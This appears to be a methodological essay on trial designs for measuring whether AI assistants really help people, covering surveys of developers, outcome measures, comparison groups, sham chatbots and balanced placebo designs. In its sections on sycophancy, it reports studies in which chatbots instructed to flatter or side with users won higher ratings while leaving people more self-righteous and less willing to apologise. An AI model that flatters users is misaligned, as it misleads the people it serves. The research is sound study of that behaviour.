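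METR calls these data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

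Time per job is a clear measure only when people mostly do one thing at a time. By late 2025, some developers were running several AI agents at once and doing unrelated work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one job had taken. If a developer starts an agent at ten, answers email, looks at the result at eleven and spends five minutes correcting it, the job took either about an hour or a few minutes, depending on whether the wait counts.

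METR had no dependable trial of the newest tools, so from February to April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics (METR, 2026). It took more care than usual, asking about speed and value separately. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value meant how much more the person's work was worth to them, their team or their managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to the three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times.

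Time saved on tasks can differ from the gain in productivity because a fast tool changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer by hand, but it matters little to the project, and the researcher probably wouldn't have built it without AI. An estimate of hours saved still counts the time saved on it in full. The same problem applies to the estimates in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covered seven of METR's own technical staff. The paper estimated a time savings factor of between 1.5 and 13 on tasks done with the coding agent Claude Code, and treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain in productivity.

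METR had several reasons to doubt the survey's answers. Answers to two of the value questions should have been roughly equivalent but weren't. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains, although their work may also differ from other people's. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

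Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. They were different people from the trial's participants and did different work, and METR asked them about value, so both findings can be true. The only study METR knows of that compared people's beliefs with field-experiment results, for the same people and on the same measure, is its own trial of early 2025. It is unknown whether the gap between beliefs and results has since widened or narrowed.

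### What an agreeable manner does to ratings

An assistant's manner also matters in conversation, though it had little to do with the developers' mistake. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge an AI that takes their side in a quarrel.

In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault. Readers had judged the storyteller to be at fault. Participants then read an AI response that either approved of the storyteller's conduct or agreed with the readers. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and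 morally unacceptable.

People rated the quality of the approving responses 9 percent higher in both experiments. They also trusted the approving AI more and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. But those who had read an approving response also rated their own behaviour in the quarrel as more right, by 2 points on a seven-point scale, and those who had chatted with the approving AI did so by 1 point. Both groups were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second.

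Because the first experiment had an outside verdict, we can tell that the higher-rated advice was what most readers would call the worse advice. The second experiment is harder to interpret. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The comparison chatbot was also instructed to disapprove, so it was not a neutral baseline. The results show the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, but not how much of it comes from flattery and how much from being told off.

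Asking participants whether the AI was impartial wouldn't have helped. When they described it in their own words, those with the approving AI called it "objective", "fair" or unbiased about as often as those with the disapproving one.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four personas of one language model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" persona had instructions to put accuracy first and to hold its ground unless the user gave a real reason to reconsider. Two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the fourth was an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, included for comparison. Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human users. All four scored between 53 and 54 percent on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up correct 81.9 percent of the time,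 the ordinary one 59.6 percent, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective persona 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Participants also rated it less respectful than any other persona. Neither sycophantic persona scored detectably higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic.

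In a separate study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, for instance to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. They wrote a draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the personas, and revised the draft themselves. Another language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. It was not told which persona had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or the last. Whether such a grader is reliable is a separate question, but it never interacted with the assistant, so its grades were not based on an impression of the assistant. The emails improved by 0.3 points on average, with no significant difference between personas.

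Naveed and Fain's results do not establish that people disliked the objective persona although it helped them as much as the ordinary one. The study measured satisfaction only in the policy discussions and writing quality only in the emails, so no participant supplied both. The writing result is also imprecise. The confidence intervals for the objective persona include final scores from 0.13 points lower to about 0.2 points higher than with the ordinary persona. Since the entire average improvement was only 0.3 points, the study could have failed to detect a difference that matters in practice. The instructions also combined disagreement with coolness by telling the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise, and users may have missed the praise more than the agreement.

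Sycophantic advice is not necessarily harmful on balance. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people each complete ten of 30 decision tasks. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill from a schedule of rates, while others depended on preferences, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic version of it, or had no conversation, and made their decision.

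Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 percent supported the user's first leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without a conversation. On tasks with a correct answer, the advice improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the conversations to push people further apart. With the more sycophantic version, which supported the user's side 77 percent of the time, people ended up about as far apart as with no conversation.

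The evidence of benefit comes mainly from the tasks with a correct answer, because participants' views can converge without their decisions improving. Participants became more confident in both kinds of task, even where nobody could check whether their confidence was justified. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants also became more confident after bad advice. A study should therefore record confidence as another of the participants' opinions.

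Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points out of 5. The studies made different comparisons, so this result does not necessarily contradict the other two. Cheng and colleagues compared approving responses with disapproving ones. Naveed and Fain found that users rated an assistant lower when it pushed back, but no higher when it flattered them more than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no reward for extra flattery. Approval ratings are therefore most likely to mislead when one assistant is franker than the other. The subject probably matters too, because few people's self-respect depends on tasks such as tax calculations.

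### When the measured outcome misleads

An outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion can still be a poor measure of help. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completes lines as the programmer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the programmer, and the third works alone on an assigned task. With all three, the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes to the code, rose by 180 percent. Commits measure activity. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by only 30 percent. Lines of code, the crudest count, rose to about 17 times the earlier level.

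The tools weren't assigned at random, so Demirer and colleagues matched each programmer who took up a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. People may still adopt a tool just as they start a busy spell, which would exaggerate the effect on activity. But all the counts come from the same people, and a busy spell alone doesn't easily explain why the increase is so much smaller at the last stage than at the first.

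Their explanation is that each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human work, such as reviewing changes. A standard formula for this is

Y = [a·X^r + (1 − a)·H^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is the stage's output, X is the incoming code, H is the human work, a is the weight of the code, and σ measures how easily code and human work can replace each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so r is −3. Suppose for illustration that X and H both start at 1 and have equal weight. Doubling the code then raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent, because the human work hasn't grown.

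More software releases do not necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps, browser extensions and other software. The number of new products rose overall, but total use of new products in the three months after their release did not increase in any of the four. The products may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves, and the researchers could judge quality only from indirect measures such as downloads and ratings.

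Random assignment doesn't fix an outcome measure that can rise without more work getting done. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three company experiments in which chance decided which of 4,867 developers got an AI coding assistant. They found that developers with access completed 26 percent more tasks, measured by pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for review. As Becker and colleagues point out, developers can split the same work into more pull requests, and AI can write longer code that does no more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Chance could explain that difference, but a count of lines would have hinted at higher productivity even though the tasks took longer with AI allowed.

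Measuring time can mislead in a similar way if a study covers only part of the day. Lobentanzer describes a study of 99 clinicians in which an AI scribe cut documentation time from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but the clinicians' after-hours time in the records system increased. Some of the work may have moved to the evening.

An outcome near the end of the chain is therefore closer to what people want from the help, but many other things affect it too. A grant application can fail because the foundation has run out of money. The charity cares most about winning grants, but with 200 volunteers, a yes-or-no result might be too crude to show a modest improvement. The graders' score is therefore a more practical main outcome, with grants won as a second one. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant writes good code can measure an earlier outcome than a company deciding whether to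 buy the assistant.

### A procedure for four kinds of help

1. Write down what should be better if the assistant helps, without mentioning what the user will think of it.
2. Define the task and the standard for finishing it before chance decides who gets the assistant.
3. Imagine a user who loved the assistant but got nothing from it, and ask whether the proposed measure could still go up. Then ask whether it could go up because of extra activity that benefits no one. If either answer is yes, look for another measure.
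4. Name one main outcome before collecting any data. Someone who measures ten things and chooses afterwards can usually find one that improved.
5. Ask for forecasts before the assignment. Ask for opinions after the work is finished but before people learn their results, with separate questions on speed, quality, effort and enjoyment. Where possible, use the same units as the main outcome, so that belief and measurement can be compared.

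For writing, the main outcome can be a blind grade of the finished text against criteria fixed in advance. It also helps to count factual errors separately, because fluent prose can hide them from both the grader and the writer. If the text has a practical purpose, the study can test whether it serves that purpose. For a complaint about a headphone order, for example, readers playing the shop's customer-service clerk could say what went wrong and what the customer wants, and the researchers could count how often they are right.

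Coding studies can measure how long developers take to finish predefined jobs to a fixed standard, such as passing tests they haven't seen and satisfying a reviewer who doesn't know which condition the job was in. This time should include corrections. When developers run several agents at once, it makes more sense to assign a whole batch of jobs to one condition and time the batch. Counts of lines, commits or pull requests can help explain a result but are poor main outcomes.

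When an AI gives advice, researchers should score the decision that the person makes after the conversation. This is easiest when the correct answer is known, as with the tax bill, or will be known by a set date, as with a forecast. Many important questions, such as who is right in a quarrel between friends, have no answer to check against. In that case, researchers can ask the person to state the friend's side and have blind raters judge how fairly they do so. The ratings would not settle who was right, but they would pick up one weakness that Cheng and colleagues found in their approving chatbot, which mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often.

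Emotional support is the exception, because the main outcome has to be the person's own report. The questions should be about the person, not the assistant, so "How lonely have you felt this week?" is better than "Did the chatbot make you feel less lonely?" Researchers can ask the first question in the same words before the study and at a fixed time afterwards, in a questionnaire that doesn't mention AI. They can also record something that other people could observe, such as whether a man who talked to the chatbot about his estranged brother has since phoned him. Whichever question researchers choose, someone who believes the chatbot helped may still remember the week as less lonely than it was, so a study of emotional support depends especially heavily on what the comparison group receives and what its members believe about it.

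## Choosing what the AI is compared with

Someone who feels better after chatting with an AI about a bad week might also have felt better after writing about it, phoning a friend or just waiting. A study's result therefore depends on which of these it compares the AI with. If the AI group also had more time, a nicer screen or more encouragement, the difference between the groups includes the effects of those things.

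Researchers have no standard comparison. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of how language models affect human performance. Some studies gave the comparison group basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that participants always have some technology. Before programmers had Copilot, for example, their editors completed words and lines for them.

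### Working without AI

The simplest comparison is with people who get no assistance. If the assistant is assigned at random, a difference in outcomes between the two groups shows that providing it had an effect, but not which part of providing it was responsible.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Some had an AI assistant in a chat window and the rest worked alone. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. But the assistant group also did a short tutorial first, and the researchers had preloaded the assistant with the report participants had to analyse. The tutorial used an unrelated exercise, so it revealed nothing about the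 problem, but it may have made people more confident. The result therefore combines the effects of the assistant, the tutorial, the preloaded report and what people believed about them.

This is the right comparison for an organisation deciding whether to introduce an assistant, as long as its people now work without AI assistance. A condition with no assistance is becoming harder to arrange, because search engines show AI-written answers above their results and word processors suggest how to complete sentences. If the charity's volunteers normally use such features and the study turns them off, it will overstate what the new assistant adds.

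Working alone may also take less time. In the decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people in the chatbot conditions talked for two and a half to four minutes before their final decision, while the others went straight to it. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from the extra time to think. The researchers could have checked this with another group that spent the same time writing down reasons for and against.

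### The same interface with the AI switched off

AI products often come with other improvements. Suppose the charity's assistant is part of a new editor that also has a checklist of what foundations look for. If the other volunteers use an ordinary word processor, the checklist alone might produce the gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, recommends giving the comparison group the same layout with the AI features disabled, and testing beforehand that the two versions are otherwise equivalent. In a coding study by Anthropic, both groups did the same warm-up, main task and quiz, but only one group had an AI assistant in the sidebar during the main task.

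If people who had the new editor but never opened the assistant improved, that would suggest, but only weakly, that the rest of the editor was helping, because people who ignore an assistant may be better writers to begin with. Randomly assigning some people to use the editor without the AI gives a clear answer.

Heart researchers use a similar design when they implant a device in every patient but switch it on in only some. In the review *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine*, Tanboga (2026) points out that this measures the effect of switching the device on, but not whether patients are better off with the implant than without it. Likewise, the charity would learn what the AI adds to the editor, but not whether the editor is worth buying. If the editor's layout slows both groups equally, comparing them won't reveal the problem. The volunteers can also see whether they have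 the AI, so their beliefs still differ.

### Whether a language model can have a placebo

A sham would make those beliefs alike, but a convincing one is hard to build. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use language models with novices who could not. They acknowledge that participants' expectations may have biased the result, and write that they could not blind participants because "no placebo for LLM treatment exists".

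That is right for their study, since nobody can mistake having no chatbot for having one, but it needs qualifying as a general statement. A placebo has to seem like the real treatment to the person who gets it and lack the ingredient under test. A sugar pill can easily do both because the patient only swallows it. A chatbot has to answer, so the user can check whether it works with each message. A volunteer who asks for a paragraph in under 100 words can count the words, and if she asks which budget line the foundation might question, she will notice that "Please go on" doesn't answer her.

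Suppose a stock reply has a 70 percent chance of seeming acceptable. If the replies succeed or fail independently, the chance that five in a row seem acceptable is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, and for ten it is 3 percent. Real users would probably notice the stock replies sooner, because one odd answer leads them to ask harder questions.

How soon they notice depends on what they want from the conversation. An inert chatbot, like ELIZA in its role as a therapist, might go undetected during a few minutes of talk about feelings, but people would notice during an afternoon of grant writing. Shams are also feasible when the AI supposedly works out of sight, as in the experiments with the webcam and the computer mouse. Zhang and colleagues' statement therefore holds for language models that people question about a task, but not for every kind of AI.

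Even a convincing sham chatbot might not be neutral. It could waste people's time or mislead them, or it could help by accident if a vague question made someone rethink an argument. Tanboga gives the same warning about sham heart procedures, where sedation and medication changes can themselves help or harm patients. In the charity example, if bad advice from the sham lowered its group's average from 64 points to 62, the real assistant would seem to add 8 points instead of 6.

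### A weaker model behind the same window

Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing the new system with another AI that works. Suppose volunteers average 67 points with an older model and 70 with the new one. Both groups use a real AI in the same chat window and have heard the same description of it, so they start with much the same expectations. The 3-point difference is then mostly due to the newer model. This comparison does not show how much AI helps compared with working alone, and both models might be very useful even if there were no difference between them.

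In their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann randomly chose whether the chatbot used GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o, independently of whether its instructions made it more sycophantic. They can therefore compare the models at each level of sycophancy.

Two models usually differ in more than ability, though. One may write longer answers, reply faster or sound friendlier. Researchers can equalise the delay and limit the length, but tone is harder to match. People who use current models every day may also recognise an old one, so it helps to ask them afterwards which model they thought they were using. The difference in results between two models will usually be smaller than the difference between a model and no assistance, and detecting a difference half the size takes about four times as many people.

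### The same model with different instructions

A study of how an assistant behaves can give both groups the same model with different instructions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a trial of MAIKE, a chatbot that analyses a student's argument, chooses critical questions to ask about it and checks each revision of the essay. The comparison chatbot had the same language model, essay editor and buttons, but only a single general instruction to act as a tutor. The researchers didn't tell students that there were two chatbots, or which one they were testing. This controls expectations well, because students with the simpler tutor had no reason to feel they were missing anything. A difference in favour of MAIKE would show that its special components together improve on a general tutor, but not which component mattered or whether either chatbot was better than none.

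The same approach can test an assistant's manner. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), one group of participants talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, combined with one of three levels of competence. With all nine combinations, the researchers can see whether the effect of warmth on people's ratings depends on how competent the chatbot seems.

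However, no assistant has a neutral manner. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, gave its comparison group an assistant with instructions to keep replies short, avoid emojis, build on what the user had said and offer new perspectives. The study measured the effect of personalisation relative to this assistant, which sounds pleasant to talk to. The effect might look larger relative to a duller one.

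Changing an AI's tone can also change the help it gives. A model told to be less warm may leave out an encouraging sentence that also contained a useful suggestion. To prevent this, researchers could have the model write its advice once and then rewrite only the tone. They could also ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study to check that both versions contain the same suggestions. Any difference in ratings would then come from the tone.

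### Matching time, attention and ritual

Tanboga describes a framework for deciding which parts of a medical treatment a sham should copy. Researchers break the treatment into parts, remove the part they want to test, and decide whether to keep, omit or imitate each of the others. In ablation for an irregular heartbeat, for example, doctors pass instruments through a vein and destroy small areas of heart tissue. Patients in the sham group can have the sedation, the access through a vein and a credible recovery period. Researchers can omit the riskier step of piercing the wall between the heart's upper chambers, because patients can't tell whether it happened. A sham has to match what participants notice, which in an AI study includes the introductory session, the typing, the wait for replies and the reminders from the research team.

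Extra attention can improve results by itself. Patients who have frequent check-ups may take their tablets more regularly, so their blood pressure can fall after a sham procedure even if believing they were treated has no effect. Early studies of renal denervation, which destroys nerves around the arteries to the kidneys, found large falls in blood pressure, but they had no comparison group or hadn't blinded patients. In a later trial with a sham procedure, blood pressure fell by only 2.4 millimetres of mercury more with the real one, with a confidence interval from 6.9 more to 2.1 less. A company that gives its AI users a weekly coaching call and everyone else nothing may overestimate the AI's benefit in the same way.

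*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) shows how a long study can give both groups the same attention. Some instructors were to use AI in their classes immediately and others had to wait at least a term, but all received the same technical support, including video conferences every two months. Every instructor in the waiting group then chose to introduce AI the following term. Because the support covered how to design AI tools for teaching, waiting instructors may have used some of those ideas in their ordinary lessons, which would make the effect of the AI look smaller. Both groups also knew which group they were in.

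The support both groups receive also affects the size of the result. Tanboga describes two trials of procedures that open narrowed heart arteries. In the first, patients were already on intensive medication, and the procedure increased their exercise time by 16.6 seconds more than a sham did (interval: 8.9 seconds less to 42 seconds more). In the second, patients took little medication for chest pain, and the procedure clearly relieved their symptoms. The trials measured different outcomes, so medication may not explain the contrast. Still, an AI assistant could likewise add little for volunteers who already have a good guide and an experienced colleague.

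Researchers can give everyone the same support without making them use it equally. Volunteers without the AI may ask colleagues for help more often, and that is part of working without an assistant. Researchers should set the same rule for both groups on when volunteers may ask, and record how often each group does.

Some trials add a third group that gets only usual care. Tanboga warns that the difference between a sham and usual care can come from attention and extra care as well as expectation. In the charity example, the sham's 4-point gain over working alone measures the effect of belief only if the sham took no extra time, gave no accidental help and brought no extra contact with the researchers.

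### Journaling and other active controls

An *active control* is a comparison activity that takes similar time and attention but lacks the feature being tested. It is especially useful in studies of mood, because almost any pleasant activity may improve how people say they feel. For example, researchers have used word games as the active control for a companion chatbot.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared AI conversation with journaling. The 334 people in the chatbot group each had three conversations of about five minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot. The topics came at random from a list that included gratitude, guilt and depression. The 193 people in the journaling group wrote for about a minute on each topic in turn. After every conversation or entry, participants rated their happiness at that moment from 0 to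 100.

On nine of the twelve topics that both groups had, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling. The advantage was larger for gloomier topics. When the researchers ranked topics by how happy people were after writing about them, the chatbot's advantage grew by about 1.4 points with each step down the list.

Heffner and colleagues checked whether people had approached the task differently because they knew they would be talking to an AI. Both groups began by writing about the topic, so the researchers compared the chatbot group's first messages with the journal entries. They found no differences in length or emotional tone, and the content was very similar. This doesn't rule out an expectation effect, because people could expect the chatbot's reply to cheer them up without writing their first message any differently.

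The two activities took about the same time in total, but people also spent longer on each topic with the chatbot, five minutes compared with one in the journal. Someone who has just recalled a time of depression may feel worse after one minute than after five, with or without a chatbot. This could help explain why the chatbot's advantage was largest for gloomy topics. The journaling was also a weak version of the activity, since entries averaged just 12 words, and the researchers note that its benefits usually take a long time to appear.

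The groups may also have differed from the start. Heffner and colleagues recruited them as separate samples and don't describe random assignment. The journaling group was 62 percent female with an average age of 37, while the chatbot group was 43 percent female and averaged 45. The pattern across topics remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and depression, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't measured. The journaling group also filled in a much longer set of wellbeing questionnaires beforehand. The researchers excluded 48 of the 382 people who began the chatbot condition, some because they hadn't finished all three conversations. If some of those people left because they disliked the chatbot, the remaining ratings are too favourable.

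The experiment is decent evidence that people feel better just after a short AI conversation than just after a very short journal entry. Heffner and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether the effect lasts. A closer comparison would randomly assign people to five minutes of writing on the same topics, with a prompt such as "Tell me more" appearing every minute or so. Any further benefit from the chatbot would have to come from the content of its replies or from people's belief that an AI was responding to them.

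### A human helper

Comparing an AI with a person is useful if the AI might replace that person, but the result depends heavily on who the person is. An assistant may do better than a student volunteer and worse than someone who has read grant applications for 20 years. A human helper also differs from a chatbot in speed, patience and how embarrassing it is to ask a basic question. Having both reply through the same text window within the same time limit removes some of these differences. To separate out the effect of people's beliefs about humans and machines, researchers also need to vary what they tell people about who is replying.

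Researchers often hope to find no difference in this comparison, but a small study that detects none hasn't shown that the AI and the human helper are equally good. In the first trial of the heart-artery procedure, for example, the difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval included the 30-second benefit that the researchers had planned to detect. To show that an AI and a human helper are equally good, researchers would need to say beforehand how large a gap would matter, and then show that the data rule out a gap that large.

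### Participants who secretly use AI

*Contamination* occurs when people in the comparison group use the treatment anyway. This is easier in an AI trial than in a drug trial, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, while a patient usually can't get the drug unless the researchers supply it, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Contamination usually makes the AI look less helpful than it is, because some of the people supposedly working alone are getting the same help.

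Cruces and colleagues told participants not to seek outside help and recorded whether they left the page. In the comparison group 31 percent left, but so did 19 percent of those with the assistant, so leaving the page wasn't proof of cheating. The researchers also saved a copy of each answer every minute. They checked the answers of people in the comparison group who had left the page for emojis, bullet points or fragments of a chat, and for sudden jumps in length like those in the answers of people who had used the assistant. They concluded that 13 percent of the comparison group had probably used AI (11 percent of those with less education and 15 percent of those with more). This method could have missed someone who read answers off a phone and typed them in.

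If researchers know how many people used AI in each group, they can estimate the effect of using it as well as the effect of having access:

effect of use = difference in average score ÷ difference in the share who used AI.

Among people with less education, 81 percent of those with the assistant used it, and 11 percent of the other group seem to have found their own. Dividing the 1.24 standard deviations by the difference in use, 0.70, gives about 1.8 standard deviations as the estimated effect of using AI. This assumes that access affected scores only through use, and that the AI people found themselves was as helpful as the assistant. The estimate applies only to people who use AI when they have access to the assistant and don't otherwise.

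Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest ways to reduce contamination, such as lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites and rewarding people for following the rules. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that participants used AI outside the study's platform, but they note that most of those doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results.

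Some interviewees also suggest an amnesty, in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty so that the researchers can exclude their data. But excluding those people from the main analysis is risky. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, suspected cheating was more common among the better educated, who also scored higher without AI. Removing them would leave a weaker comparison group and make the assistant look better. It is safer to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group and use the admissions for an additional estimate like the one above.

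AI help can also spread between participants, for example when a volunteer who has the assistant passes a good template to a friend who doesn't. Researchers can limit this by assigning everyone in a team or office to the same condition.

### Refusal and disappointment

Some people won't take part if they might have to work without AI, as METR found with software developers. Medical trials also struggle to recruit. In one sham-controlled trial of ablation, only 262 of 1,199 invited patients agreed and entered. If people refuse before they are assigned to a group, the comparison is still fair, but it may not apply to those who refused. If they leave after learning their group, the groups may no longer be alike. Researchers should record who declines and why, and compare dropout between groups. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, 64 percent of those with the assistant finished, compared with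 66 percent of those without. Shortening the period without AI, or offering an older model instead of none, can make people more willing to take part.

People who stay may be disappointed, which can affect how hard they work. Methodologists call it *resentful demoralisation* when people make less effort because they know they have missed out on something good, and *compensatory rivalry* when they work harder to prove they can do without it. In the charity example, if discouragement lowered the average of those working alone from 60 points to 58, the assistant would appear to add 12 points instead of 10, and if rivalry raised it to 62, only 8.

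Discouraged people may spend less time on the task, revise less or quit early, and rivals may do the opposite. These signs are ambiguous because an assistant changes how long people need to work. A clearer test is a short task that everyone does without AI, once before the assignment and once after. If the comparison group does worse the second time, its motivation has probably fallen. If only the difference between groups changes, the cause is less certain, because people may have learned something from the assistant.

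The best protection is a comparison that doesn't feel like a loss, such as MAIKE's simpler tutor. If that isn't possible, researchers can promise everyone access afterwards. Cruces and colleagues offered their comparison group the assistant at the end, and 62 percent were interested. They also based payment on how each person ranked among people in the same condition and education group, so nobody without the AI had to compete for money against someone who had it. Telling participants about this rule in advance would remove one reason to give up.

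### Matching the comparison to the question

| Question | Compare the assistant with | What else the difference may include |
|---|---|---|
| Should an organisation introduce it? | Whatever people use now | Belief, training, attention and a better interface, which may all be part of the benefit |
| Does the AI add anything to the software around it? | The same interface with the AI switched off | Belief, disappointment or rivalry |
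| Does an AI feature that works out of sight do more than belief alone? | A sham | Harm or accidental help from the sham |
| Is the new model better than the old one? | The old model in an identical window | Speed, length and tone of the replies |
| Does a friendly manner change ratings or results? | The same model giving the same advice more plainly | Changes in the advice that came with the change of tone |
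| Does talking to an AI improve mood more than reflecting alone? | Journaling, with equal time on each topic | Belief, and the effect of getting any reply at all |
| Could it replace a human helper? | That kind of helper, with the same time limit | Beliefs about people and machines, and the skill of the particular helper |
| Does starting now bring a benefit over waiting? | Delayed access with the same support | Belief, and ideas that the waiting group adopts early |

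## Varying what people are told and what they receive

The charity example has only three groups, and everyone who used the working assistant believed it helped. To find out whether the assistant's 6-point gain over the sham also holds for sceptics, the charity needs a fourth group of volunteers who use the working assistant but think it does nothing useful.

The *told/received design* includes that group. Researchers randomly assign what each person gets and, separately, what that person is told it is. Half of the people who get the real thing are told it is real and half are told it isn't, and the people who get the substitute are split the same way. In medicine this is called the balanced placebo design. Two of the four groups are told something false, which raises ethical problems.

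### Alcohol and caffeine

The design became known through research on drinking. Miller (1995) recalls in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* that the dominant view in the early 1970s attributed alcoholics' loss of control over their drinking to an automatic physical reaction to alcohol. Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested this view in 1973 in an experiment they presented as a taste test. They gave some people vodka and tonic and others plain tonic, and separately varied which drink they said it was. People drank more if they thought their drink contained vodka, but whether it actually did made no detectable difference.

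Making people believe a false description takes some staging. In *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches*, a study of the startle reflex, researchers poured juice and water from a vodka bottle while participants watched. They had secretly misted the drinks with alcohol and floated 2 millilitres of it on top, so that the drinks smelled and tasted alcoholic.

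That study had no group that drank alcohol but was told it was juice. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* left out the same group for ethical reasons, and treated the other three as enough to separate the physical effects of alcohol from the psychological ones. Three groups are enough if believing that you have drunk alcohol has the same effect whether or not you have. But you can't test that with only three groups, and the charity's three groups have the same limitation.

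Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues (2010), in *Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, tested all four combinations with caffeine. They randomly assigned 180 healthy adults to capsules containing 300 milligrams of caffeine, about as much as in three cups of coffee, or capsules without any. Participants took their assigned capsules on two mornings, 48 hours apart, once from a bottle labelled "caffeine" and once from a bottle labelled "placebo", in random order. Just beforehand, the investigators stressed what caffeine does and what a placebo doesn't do, and participants signed a statement about it. Over the next four hours, participants repeatedly marked on a 100-millimetre line how energetic they felt, and staff who didn't know the design took their blood pressure.

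The results for the 168 people analysed are differences added up over the four hours, so dividing them by four gives the average difference during that time. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Effect | Energy (mm × hours) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg × hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine, when the label read "placebo" | 20.8 (3.8 to 37.8) | 28.4 (20.5 to 36.4) |
| "Caffeine" label, when the capsules held none | 16.6 (4.1 to 29.0) | 1.2 (−3.0 to 5.4) |
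| "Caffeine" label, when the capsules held caffeine | 8.4 (−4.2 to 21.0) | −0.2 (−4.6 to 4.1) |
| Caffeine and its label together | 29.5 (11.9 to 47.1) | 29.9 (22.3 to 37.6) |

Caffeine raised people's energy ratings by about 5 millimetres on average, and the label alone raised them by about 4. Caffeine also raised blood pressure by about 7 points, but the label had no detectable effect on it. Judged by the ratings alone, the label would have seemed nearly as effective as caffeine.

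If the two effects simply added up, caffeine with the right label should have raised the energy score by 20.8 + 16.6 = 37.4, but it raised the score by 29.5. The label seemed to do only about half as much for people who received caffeine as for people who didn't. Hammami and colleagues suspect that the two effects are less than additive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Additivity also matters in drug trials, which subtract the placebo group's result from the drug group's. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) explains that this gives the drug's own effect only if belief contributes equally to both results.

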